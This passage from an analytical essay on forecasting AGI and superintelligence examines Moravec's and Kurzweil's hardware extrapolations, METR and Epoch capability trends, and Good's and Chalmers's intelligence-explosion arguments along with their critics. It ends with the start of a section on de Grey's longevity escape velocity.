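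This is a serious problem for anyone who counts Kurzweil's trend lines and the experts' dates as two independent pieces of evidence. However, Fisher and Severini infer the influence rather than measure it. Nobody asked the respondents whether they had read Kurzweil or accepted his view of history, and some may have based their dates on their own research. A person can also think AGI is worth discussing and still expect it to take two centuries. A good test of the suspicion would be to survey researchers chosen for some other reason and see whether their dates are much later.

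People can also share assumptions and reach different conclusions. The sceptics Fisher and Severini describe include Theodore Modis, whose research supplied much of the data in Kurzweil's 2005 book. Like Kurzweil, Modis believes that a simple curve can describe the long history of technology, but he chooses an S-curve and expects growth to level off. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about how long the levelling off will take.

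Fisher and Severini identify one way a shared belief could help the forecast come true. If companies and governments all believe that AGI is inevitable, each has a strong reason to build it first, and their competition makes AGI more likely and probably earlier. That is the one belief that nearly everyone in the table shares, and companies and governments could act on it without agreeing about whether AGI will be good.

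## Extrapolated trends in computing and AI performance

Moravec and Kurzweil got their dates by estimating how much computing the human brain does, measuring how fast computing was getting cheaper, and calculating the year in which an affordable computer would match the brain. This method dates only the hardware, so the forecaster still has to add any delay for the software.

### From the retina to a year

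Moravec first estimated the computing power needed to match the human brain in 1988 and revised the estimate ten years later. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, started from the retina, because robot vision programs already did a similar job. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each signalling an edge or a movement in its own patch of the image, and the retina handles about ten images a second. Moravec estimated that a robot's program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. Matching the retina therefore takes 1,000,000 × 100 × 10, or a billion, instructions a second, which is 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching it would take 100 million MIPS.

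Moravec estimated that matching the human brain would take about 100 million MIPS. A personal computer in 1997 ran at a little over 100 MIPS, so computing power had to grow about a millionfold, or double 20 times. By his figures, it was doubling every year, after doubling every 18 months in the 1980s and every two years before that. Twenty doublings would take until 2017 at the yearly rate, or until 2027 at the 18-month rate. Moravec predicted that cheap machines would have the necessary power in the 2020s.

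In multiplying by size, Moravec assumed that the rest of the brain does about as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina. He used chess to check the resulting estimate. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had special chips that did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one-thirtieth, and he took this as support for the estimate. But he had no independent measure of Kasparov's efficiency, and if Deep Blue had needed only a tenth of the computing power, an efficiency of one three-hundredth would have seemed about as plausible.

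Moravec also had to explain why AI made so little progress between 1960 and 1990, while computers improved enormously. He argued that shrinking budgets had cancelled out the falling price of computing. AI researchers had $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s but $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s, so the typical AI program ran at about 1 MIPS throughout, a speed he compared to the brainpower of an insect. In the 1990s the machines available to researchers got faster, and soon programs were reading text and recognising speech.

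Hanson and Moravec (1998) debated the implications of the claim that AI progress depends on the median researcher's computer. Hanson asked why, if that were true, one shouldn't fire most of the researchers and give the rest supercomputers. AI companies have since done something similar by training a few models on enormous clusters of chips, so the price of a home computer is no longer a good guide to how much computing power a laboratory can afford. Moravec also told Hanson that human intuition requires terabytes of accumulated knowledge as well as fast hardware.

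Grace (2015) reports that by 2009 he had moved his date and expected the gap to take another 20 to 30 years to close. He attributed the delay to a slowdown in price cuts since 1990. A home computer had reached about 10,000 MIPS, leaving 13 doublings to go, so his new estimate allowed 18 to 27 months for each. Grace knew of no evidence for the slowdown and thought recent hardware prices fitted his earlier estimate.

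### Kurzweil's law and his two dates

Kurzweil derives his dates from what he calls the law of accelerating returns. In Sandberg's summary, each stage of an evolutionary process creates better methods that the next stage uses, so the rate of progress rises exponentially. Success also attracts more resources, which increases the exponential rate itself. Any single technology eventually reaches its limits, but people then switch to another and the overall growth continues. Kurzweil applies the law to biological evolution as well as to technology.

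Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, gave the idea a simple mathematical form. Suppose that computing power is proportional to W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. Then

dW/dt = cW

where c is a constant, and both quantities grow exponentially. Kurzweil then added spending that also rises exponentially, which makes the growth faster than exponential.

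Feedback doesn't guarantee exponential growth. Sandberg discusses the more general equation dX/dt = gX^φ, where X is knowledge and φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. Growth is exponential only if φ is exactly 1. Above 1, knowledge reaches infinity in a finite time. At 0.5 there is still feedback, but knowledge grows only with the square of time. The argument about evolution gives no reason to choose one value over another, so the law needs support from data.

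In his 2005 book, Kurzweil plotted 49 machines from across the twentieth century by the number of calculations per second that $1,000 would buy. That number doubled every three years at the beginning of the century, every two years in the middle, and about every year by 2005. The machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. His best evidence is that growth began long before Moore's law and continued through four changes of technology. He expected the sixth technology to be three-dimensional chips built from molecules.

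Kurzweil collected three estimates of the brain's computing capacity, each based on a part of the nervous system that researchers had imitated in software. Moravec's estimate, based on the retina, was 10¹⁴ calculations a second for the whole brain. Programs that locate sounds about as well as people do gave the same figure, and a simulated piece of the cerebellum gave 10¹⁵. Kurzweil used 10¹⁶ to be cautious. On his chart, $1,000 would buy that much computing in 2025, but he expected specialised chips and idle computers on the internet to bring the date forward to around 2020. He expected the software about a decade later, in 2029, based on his judgement of how long scientists would need to scan the brain and work out how each region operates, not on the computing trend.

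Kurzweil used a different threshold to date the singularity to 2045. He assumed that the world would spend $1 trillion a year on computing by 2030. In the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second, so a year's spending would buy 10²⁶, about the capacity of ten billion human brains. He did not call this the singularity, because it would not yet greatly expand human intelligence. He set the threshold at the level he projected for the mid-2040s, when $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second and a year's spending would buy a billion times the capacity of all human brains today. He didn't explain why he chose a factor of a billion instead of a thousand or a trillion.

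Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ takes about 30 doublings. To get there between the early 2030s and 2045, the computing that $1,000 buys would have to double roughly every five months. At one doubling a year, the pace Kurzweil reported in 2005, $1,000 would not buy 10²⁶ until about 2062. The 2045 date therefore depends on growth continuing to accelerate.

### How far an error moves the date

A large error in the brain estimate causes a much smaller error in the date, because each factor of two shifts the date by only one doubling time. A thousandfold error shifts it by about ten doubling times, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The table shows the delay if the brain needs more computing than the forecaster assumed.

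| Computing the brain needs | Doublings | Delay at 12 months each | At 16 months | At 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the estimate | 3.3 | 3 years | 4 years | 7 years |
| 1,000 times the estimate | 10 | 10 years | 13 years | 20 years |
| 100,000 times the estimate | 16.6 | 17 years | 22 years | 33 years |

The last row is less extreme than it looks. Kurzweil's own figures run from 10¹⁴, for imitating what the brain does, to 10¹⁹, for copying a particular person's brain. Grace cites an estimate by Sandberg and Bostrom of 10¹⁸ for a model that simulates the brain as a network of firing neurons. Kurzweil calculated that a thousandfold error would shift his forecast by only about eight years, because he expected the doublings to get quicker.

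Errors of this kind only delay the predicted date. A much bigger objection to Kurzweil's forecast is that more computing power would not be enough to produce human-level AI. If this is right, human-level AI could arrive centuries after computers match the brain's computing power, or before then if clever software can manage with less. The objection doesn't make human-level AI implausible, but it does mean that the calculation can't predict when it will arrive.

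### Objections to the curves

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in a 2011 essay for *Technology Review* that human-level AI would need new software, because running existing programs faster wouldn't be enough. The forecasting research group AI Impacts sets out their argument step by step in *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015). People could get this software by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch, but Allen and Greaves didn't expect any of these to succeed by 2045.

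Allen and Greaves thought a "complexity brake" would slow the study of the brain. In their view, as scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, so each further step is harder than the last. Computing power could therefore keep doubling while neuroscience advanced slowly. They disputed the timing of a singularity but allowed that one might happen one day.

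Kurzweil complained in *Kurzweil Responds* (2011) that Allen had cited only his 2001 essay and seemed not to have read the 2005 book, written to answer this kind of objection. The book's main reply is that the brain's design is simpler than it looks. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil had estimated the genome's design information at 23 million bytes, less than Microsoft Word. The book raised the figure to between 30 and 100 million bytes after compression, still tiny compared with the information in an adult's neural connections. He argues that the genome specifies a process with a good deal of randomness, and experience fills in the rest. For the cerebellum, which holds more than half of the brain's neurons, a few genes describe a pattern of four cell types that repeats billions of times.

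Even a short design can be very hard to discover. Kurzweil compares the brain to the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly detailed picture that comes from a one-line formula. Someone who had only the picture might never find the formula. Neuroscientists are in a similar position, because they can observe the brain but don't have the design that produces it.

Since 2011, engineers have built today's language models without a detailed understanding of the brain, an approach closest to the third of Allen and Greaves's routes. The complexity brake is therefore a weaker reason to expect delay than it seemed. Kurzweil expected brain scanning to help produce the software, but it contributed little to these models. Even if human-level AI arrives in 2029, as he predicted, he will have been largely wrong about how the software was developed. Allen and Greaves never calculated how strong the brake was, and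 as AI Impacts points out, qualitative claims like Allen's can't show whether a particular date is too early.

Theodore Modis expects an S-curve because he thinks that nothing in nature follows a pure exponential. Sandberg gives the equation for this kind of growth, which mathematicians call logistic, as

dX/dt = rX(K − X)

where K is the ceiling. When X is at 1% of its ceiling, it grows only 1% more slowly than an exponential would. At 10% of the ceiling, the difference is still only 10%. Ordinary noise in the data can hide a gap of that size, so the early part of a curve contains almost no information about where the ceiling is.

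The ceiling greatly changes the forecast. Modis calculates that a quantity which has reached the "knee" of the curve, where Kurzweil expects the explosion, has only about a hundredfold growth left, or fewer than seven doublings. Kurzweil's 2045 threshold requires $1,000 to buy about 10¹⁷ times as much computing as it did in 2005.

Kurzweil accepts that every single technology follows an S-curve, but replies that a new one takes over when the old one flattens. American oil production, a standard example of logistic growth, gives him some support. It peaked in 1970 and declined for decades, as an S-curve would suggest, but then fracking raised it to new records. Kurzweil also calculates that physics would allow a one-kilogram computer to perform at least 10⁴² calculations a second, so the physical limit is very far off. Neither point establishes when further progress will come. Four successful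 changes of technology are fair evidence that a fifth will follow, but it might arrive ten years after the old technology stalls.

Nordmann doubts that technology in general is accelerating. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and nuclear power, and child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80% in those years. Nordmann, born in 1956, thinks computing and reproductive medicine are the main changes he has seen. He attributes the steep rise in productivity since 1750 to capitalism, which creates markets and divides labour more finely, and he argues that rising productivity isn't the same as technological progress. He says Moore's law held partly because chipmakers adopted it as a plan and spent heavily to meet it.

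Nordmann's comparison with his grandmother counts against Kurzweil's broader claim that the overall rate of progress, which nobody knows how to measure, doubles every decade. It doesn't count against the fall in the price of computing, which Nordmann agrees has happened as Moore's law predicted. One reader commented under the article that past acceleration is only supporting evidence, and that the the important question is whether enough processing power can somehow produce a self-improving AI.

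Nordmann's argument is stronger when he criticises people who apply the curve to other fields. In 2002 people could send a computer 2 bits a minute directly from the brain, and by 2006 they could send 40. Enthusiasts extrapolated from this progress and expected such links to be as fast as speech by 2020, although a true exponential through the two points would reach that speed by about 2013. They ignored the exhausting concentration that each bit required. Nordmann makes a similar point about medical chips that take many more measurements from a drop of blood. Doctors already have more data than they can use, and without advances in physiology and pathology they won't be able to use the extra measurements to predict who is about to fall ill. The same warning applies to any forecast of longer lives that relies on the falling price of reading DNA.

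### Trends in what AI can do

Forecasters now often extrapolate the performance of AI systems directly. This avoids having to estimate the brain's computing power. It also avoids assuming that software will keep up with hardware, because a system's performance reflects both.

The most widely used trend comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to the models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts, regardless of how long the model itself runs. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, put GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, at 16 hours or more.

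The doubling time depends on the start date of the trend. In the January table it was 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave 4.2 months for a stricter measure, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. Errors in the horizons themselves matter much less. In March 2026 METR corrected its method and cut some recent values by up to 20%, a third of a doubling.

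To get a date, a forecaster picks a horizon that seems important and counts the doublings needed to reach it, as Moravec did. The table starts from a horizon of 16 hours in March 2026 and uses a working year of 2,000 hours.

| Task length | Doublings needed | Date at 89 days each | At 4 months | At 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 3.4 | Early 2027 | Spring 2027 | Early 2028 |
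| One working year | 7 | Late 2027 | Mid-2028 | Late 2029 |
| A 40-year career | 12.3 | Early 2029 | Spring 2030 | Autumn 2032 |

All nine dates fall within six years, a far narrower spread than in the brain calculation. But the starting point is already at the limit of what METR can measure, because METR says on its tracker that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Once a model completes nearly all of them, the results can't show whether its horizon is 20 hours or 200. Longer tasks would fix this, but someone has to pay skilled people to spend weeks on each one. Until METR has such tasks, nobody can use this measure to check whether the trend has continued, sped up or flattened since early 2026.

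The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses METR's trend in a model of when AI will automate programming and what would follow, including AI speeding up AI research. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026 by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, puts the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. Using 4.5 months instead of 4 delays the date when AI can handle tasks that take a person a working year by only three and a half months. The threshold for replacing a programmer matters more. At the 4-month rate, requiring AI to handle career-length tasks rather than month-long ones delays the date by three years.

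Epoch AI, a research group, combines scores from many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. Extending that earlier rate from GPT-4's score of 125.8 in March 2023 gives about 154 for September 2026. Epoch's page on GPT-6 Astra lists 167 for that month. Progress therefore sped up, whereas Modis would lead people to expect a slowdown.

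At 15 points a year, the index will reach about 230 at the end of 2030. Nobody knows what that score would mean, because no point on the scale marks human-level AI, let alone superintelligence. Moravec's calculation, by contrast, had a defined endpoint, although a doubtful one.

Both trends also depend on spending. Better performance comes from cheaper computing, better methods and much larger budgets, but budgets can't outgrow the economy forever. During the long stall Moravec described, budgets shrank as fast as computing prices fell, so the computing power available to AI programs barely grew.

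Even if METR's trend continues for years, predicting superintelligence from it requires several further assumptions. Success on self-contained software tasks has to carry over to work with vague goals, other people and no automatic scoring. A model that completes a year-long task half the time has to become reliable enough to depend on. And doing what a skilled person could do in a year has to lead to doing what no person could do at all. METR's measure can't track that last step because it grades tasks by how long people take, and a proof that no mathematician could ever find has no human completion time.

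## Theoretical arguments for and against an intelligence explosion

No trend in past data covers the step from human-level AI to superintelligence, so people who expect that step to be quick need a theory of why. Most use some version of the argument I. J. Good published in 1965.

### Good's argument

Good reasoned that because his ultraintelligent machine would be better than any person at every intellectual activity, it would also be better at designing machines. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that people would never need to invent anything else, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to control it.

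Good also expected machines to pass through the human level quickly. The British scientist B. V. Bowden had said on television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, because it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that such a machine would be a bad investment. But he thought that if engineers could build one, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost, though he gave no calculation for this.

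The argument shows at most that the machine could design something better than itself. It doesn't establish how much better the next machine would be, how long the design would take, or whether the one after that would be harder to improve. "Unquestionably" is therefore too strong, and much of the later theory is an attempt to fill this gap.

### Chalmers's version

The philosopher David Chalmers rebuilt the argument in his 2010 paper *The Singularity*, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

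1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

In Chalmers's argument, "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI before about 2040, but he put the chance of it arriving before 2100 at somewhat over one half. The argument doesn't depend on either opinion. A reader could accept every premise and still expect superintelligence in 2300, because Chalmers argues for plausibility and commits to very little about timing.

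Chalmers relies mainly on brain emulation to argue that there will be AI. He reasons that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to copy its workings, and that the copy would be an AI. Penrose and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus both denied that computers could reproduce human thought. Chalmers answers that if brains exploit some special physical process, engineers could build a machine that exploits it too. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it faster. But only creatures whose ancestors evolved intelligence can ask how hard it was to evolve, so its evolution on Earth may tell us little about the difficulty. Partly for this reason, Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role in his reply to 26 commentaries on the paper, a reply also titled *The Singularity*.

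The step from AI to AI+ requires a method that engineers can extend. Chalmers points out that human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but better sex wouldn't make the children geniuses. Brain emulation has the same problem, because copying a brain more accurately doesn't make it more intelligent. Machine learning looks easier to extend. Developers have repeatedly improved today's language models, which are built with it, by using more data, more computing power and better training.

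The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the 49th successor is over a hundred times as intelligent as the first machine. Chalmers supports the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He says that their design abilities differed by a fairly small amount, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance.

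In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad argues that this comparison is far too weak. It comes from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it doesn't show what would happen after dozens of rounds of improvement. He also argues that intelligence isn't the same as design ability, since some people who were probably more intelligent than their contemporary Turing couldn't have designed a computer. Thorstad is right on both points. Chalmers had no proof of the thesis. He wrote in his reply to commentators that the prospects for an explosion might depend largely on it, and he was disappointed that none of them had focused on it.

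An audience member at Berkeley suggested a useful test of Good's reasoning to Chalmers. A superteacher would be better than any existing teacher at every kind of teaching. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion." Hardly anyone believes this, and one likely reason is that pupils' brains limit what any teacher can achieve. An advocate of the intelligence explosion can fairly reply that machine designers don't have to work with a fixed brain, though Good's wording alone doesn't include this point.

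Chalmers attaches the phrase "absent defeaters" to every premise. A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using an ability they have to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a shortage of resources, a lack of interest or a ban. He doesn't let the term cover everything that might prevent an explosion, because then the conclusion would be trivial. He thought the most likely defeaters were motivational, meaning that people or machines might choose not to continue. When he raised the possibility of a ban at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the American government wouldn't try one, since a foreign power might then build such systems first. Chalmers doesn't estimate the probability that no defeater occurs, which a forecast based on his conclusion would need.

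### One equation for whether and when

The proportionality thesis becomes easier to examine as an equation. Let X be the capability of AI systems, and suppose that AI does the work of improving AI. Then the equation that Sandberg discusses for the growth of knowledge applies to X:

dX/dt = gX^φ

Here g sets the pace at the start, and φ is again the strength of the feedback, with exponential growth at exactly 1. Doubling X multiplies the rate of progress by 2^φ. When φ is above 1, the solution is

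X(t) = [X₀^(1−φ) − (φ−1)gt]^(−1/(φ−1))

where X₀ is the starting level. The bracket shrinks steadily as time passes. When it reaches zero, X becomes infinite, and that happens at

t* = X₀^(1−φ) / (g(φ−1))

The table uses X₀ = 1 and g = 0.05 a year, so capability starts out growing at 5% a year in every row.

| φ | Years until X is 1,000 times its starting level | Years until X becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
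| 0.5 | 1,225 | Never |
| 0.9 | 199 | Never |
| 1 | 138 | Never |
| 1.1 | 100 | 200 |
| 1.5 | 39 | 40 |

Whether and when X diverges depends on φ, whose value is uncertain. A forecaster who can't tell whether φ is 0.9 or 1.1 doesn't know if X will ever diverge. Even if φ is known to exceed 1, the time to divergence could be 40 years, 200 years or, if φ is 1.01, 2,000 years.

The middle column is much less sensitive to φ around 1. Raising φ from 0.9 to 1.1 changes the last column from "never" to a date, but it only halves the time needed for a thousandfold gain. Doubling g also halves that time. For forecasting when machines will be a thousand times as capable as they are now, g therefore matters at least as much as whether the curve diverges.

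Hardly anyone thinks that capability will become infinite. An equation that predicts infinite capability by a certain date must stop working by then, and it can stop working long before. Thorstad cites a 1960 model that fitted past population growth and predicted an infinite human population by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations projected in 2019 that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

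### How long each cycle takes

The equation treats improvement as continuous, but developers improve AI in rounds, using each model to help build the next. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, shows that improving in rounds makes divergence much harder. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so X stays finite however large the gains are.

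For X to diverge, the time per round has to approach zero quickly enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. Suppose AIs that work as researchers run on the chips they design and take two years to double the chips' speed. Now that they run twice as fast, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, for a total of four years. But if the rounds took 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total would grow without limit and X would never diverge.

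That second pattern is hardly reassuring, though. After ten years of it, the machines would have completed more than 12,000 rounds.

The rounds of improvement vary in length. Rewriting the software around a model can take seconds, better training takes months, and replacing today's most advanced chipmaking method could take decades. According to the Forethought paper, it is very unlikely that all of these times can shrink towards zero. The paper describes a more plausible path, in which progress is exponential at human speed and then accelerates as AI takes over the research and shortens the rounds. When the rounds can't get any shorter, progress becomes exponential again at machine speed, and it finally levels off. Progress on this path never becomes infinite, but it could still produce superintelligence before most institutions had time to react. Even a constant tenfold speed-up would produce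 a decade's worth of progress each year.

### What each objection would rule out

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the Australian AI researcher Walsh (2016) argued against runaway growth but predicted superhuman AI in 30 or 40 years, roughly 2046 to 2056. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, and disputes only the claims about what happens next. Neither denies that machines could surpass people. The table shows what would follow if each objection were correct.

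| Objection | Raised by | Effect on an explosion | Effect on superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faster mind isn't a better one | Walsh | Faster chips alone won't cause it | None |
| Skill at a task isn't skill at improving oneself | Walsh | Prevents it until AI can do AI research | People would have to do the work |
| Improvements get harder to find | Walsh and Thorstad | Prevents it if research effort can't keep up | Delays it |
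| One slow step holds up the rest | Thorstad | Slows it or cuts it short | Delays it |
| Physics and resources set limits | Walsh and Thorstad | Ends it at some level | None, unless the limit is close to human ability |
| No computer can do what a brain does | Dreyfus and Penrose | Prevents it on ordinary computers | Makes it unlikely on ordinary computers |

Walsh argues that speed alone does not produce intelligence, borrowing Vinge's example of a dog that would be unlikely to play chess however fast it thought. The example is a good reply to the claim that faster chips will turn a weak AI into a strong one, but a poor one once a machine can do research, because such a machine already has the relevant ability and the dog does not. Chalmers imagines a being that could do in one second what the hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. Such a being would surely count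 as superintelligent for most purposes, even if a human team could eventually reach all of its ideas.

Walsh pointed out in 2016 that deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition but had not improved deep learning itself. People had made all the improvements to the algorithms. His observation was reasonable at the time, but AI has since found faster ways to multiply matrices, a basic operation in neural networks, and it now writes code and runs experiments for new AI systems. People still direct most of this work, so the objection still holds in part.

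Walsh also asks why human intelligence should be the tipping point, when it is only one level on a range that runs from cockroaches upwards. Chalmers's argument doesn't require it to be, because he allows that the loop could start with a system far below human level overall, provided it was good enough at designing its successor.

Diminishing returns could prevent an intelligence explosion even if each machine designs a better one. Suppose the first machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, the next improves on it by 5%, the next by 2.5%, and so on. The improvements never stop, but no machine becomes much more than 21% more intelligent than the original designer. Thorstad thinks research usually goes this way, because people make the easy discoveries first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one per billion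 in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of research on computer chips fell by a factor of eighteen. He adds that the difficulty lies in the problems themselves, so replacing human researchers with machines won't remove it.

Yet chips kept improving throughout those years, because the industry kept adding researchers and money. What matters is whether AI could supply its own growing research force. The Forethought paper discusses this with a standard model from economics:

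dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

A is the efficiency of AI software, L is the number of researchers, and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is usually below 1, because people working at the same time duplicate one another's work. β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If the number of human researchers is fixed and β is above zero, growth is slower than exponential, as Thorstad expects.

If AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to A. The exponent on A becomes 1 + λ − β, which takes the place of φ and exceeds 1 only if λ is larger than β. With λ at 0.5, a β of 0.4 gives an exponent of 1.1 and explosive growth, while a β of 0.6 gives an exponent of 0.9 and growth that gradually slows. Thorstad's examples show convincingly that β is above zero in many fields, but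 an explosion can still happen if extra researchers speed up progress enough for λ to exceed β.

This model describes an explosion in the number of AI workers, because A measures efficiency and the workers needn't become more intelligent. Growth could be faster if they also become more intelligent, and it will be slower if the chips can't run enough experiments to keep them all busy.

Thorstad expects bottlenecks to limit how much AI research can speed up, since mining, building factories and generating power all take time. If nine-tenths of a process became infinitely fast and the other tenth didn't speed up, the whole process would be only ten times as fast. This is a strong argument against Bostrom's model of an explosion, in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. It is a much weaker argument against superintelligence within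 a few decades, because even a tenfold speed-up would be enormous.

Everyone in this debate accepts that growth in intelligence has to stop somewhere. The best transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom, and some mathematical problems are beyond any computer. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had stopped close to the highest possible intelligence. Walsh agrees there is no reason to place the limit near human level, but he sees little reason to place it far above that level. The unsolvable mathematical problems don't help locate the limit, since people can't solve them either.

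Thorstad also observes that exponential growth in computing power has usually brought only linear gains in performance, for instance at chess, Go and weather forecasting. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

Whether progress in intelligence is linear or exponential depends on the scale used to measure it. A chess rating is a logarithm of playing strength, so if a player's rating rises at a constant rate, their odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Nobody has established which kind of scale suits intelligence, and Walsh concedes that his case against exponential growth depends on the choice. Whether intelligence diverges to infinity on some date depends less on the scale, because if a quantity goes to infinity, its logarithm does too.

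Thorstad's general objection is that advocates are making an extraordinary claim and need extraordinary evidence. That is a fair objection to Bostrom's claim, but Chalmers's is much weaker. By Thorstad's own arithmetic, intelligence that doubled every two years would grow a thousandfold in twenty years, well within the "decades" that Chalmers allows. Sustaining that rate would still be difficult, but the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for roughly half a century without an intelligence explosion.

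### Measurements of AI doing AI research

AI companies have begun to report how much of their own research their models do. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI also relied on its own measurements. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

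These shares don't translate directly into speed. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because researchers can use the time they save for something else, or smaller, because they have to check the AI's work.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the feedback loop in AI research. Cunningham works at METR, and most of his co-authors are academic economists. They ask whether AI progress would undergo a "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that it would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stayed fixed. Better algorithms can make the next discovery easier or harder. They also make models more capable, and those models can help find better algorithms. The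 acceleration is self-sustaining if a 1% improvement in algorithms, through both effects combined, raises the rate of further improvement by more than 1% (φ > 1 in the growth equation).

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would become self-sustaining only if each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the effect has been about 9% since coding agents came out. But they also find that the effect has been growing recently, so they don't rule out that it could reach the threshold soon.

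The paper calls the estimate a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and the result could easily be wrong by enough to change the answer. Two studies it cites put the yearly gain in the efficiency of the whole training process at 3.5 times and 10 times. The choice between them changes the estimated return to research by a factor of about 1.8, slightly more than the ratio between 9% and 15%. The paper reports finding no data on how much computing power AI companies use to run AI systems as researchers. The companies could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing figures they already have.

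A better estimate still wouldn't settle how far the process would go. Progress might speed up for a while and then stall, because AI helps more with some parts of the work than others. It is especially useful where results are easy to check, such as making a program run faster on a given chip. But if that program already runs at 50% of the best possible efficiency, AI can at most double its speed. On the other hand, AI progress can stay very fast even if the research loop remains below the threshold, because more capable models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips.

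Cunningham and colleagues also separate the abilities that help with AI research from the broader abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. AI might get rapidly better at designing algorithms without improving nearly as much at tasks where success is hard to check. Chalmers similarly warned in 2010 that programming ability might explode without the ability to solve scientific or social problems growing with it. An explosion in one field wouldn't amount to superintelligence as Bostrom defines it, which requires outperforming people in practically every field.

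## Mortality statistics and the arithmetic of longevity escape velocity

De Grey's argument for escape velocity and Good's argument for an intelligence explosion both contain a feedback loop. De Grey's is easier to check because governments have counted deaths by age for well over a century.

### From one treatment to the next

In *Bootstrapping Our Way to an Ageless Future*, de Grey (2007) imagined a group of 60-year-olds with about 30 years left to live. In 2031 they receive treatments that double their remaining years. Twenty years later they are 80 but have the bodies of typical 60-year-olds, and they need treatment again.

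The 2031 treatments would work less well the second time, because they remove only the kinds of damage that are easy to repair. At 60, a person has 60 years' worth of both easy and difficult damage. At 80, the same person has 20 years' worth of easy damage and 80 of difficult damage, so the old treatments might make the body only ten years younger, and the next round would do even less. The patients would then need better treatments, which researchers would have had 20 years to develop. But if a treatment tripled the one year of life a two-year-old mouse has left, researchers would have only two years to improve it, and de Grey concedes that they would achieve almost nothing in that time.

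He estimates that researchers would have to halve the damage they can't repair about every 40 years, a reduction of only 1.7% a year, and could progress more slowly after that. The estimate applies only once treatments can give middle-aged people 20 or 30 extra years, and no such treatments exist yet.

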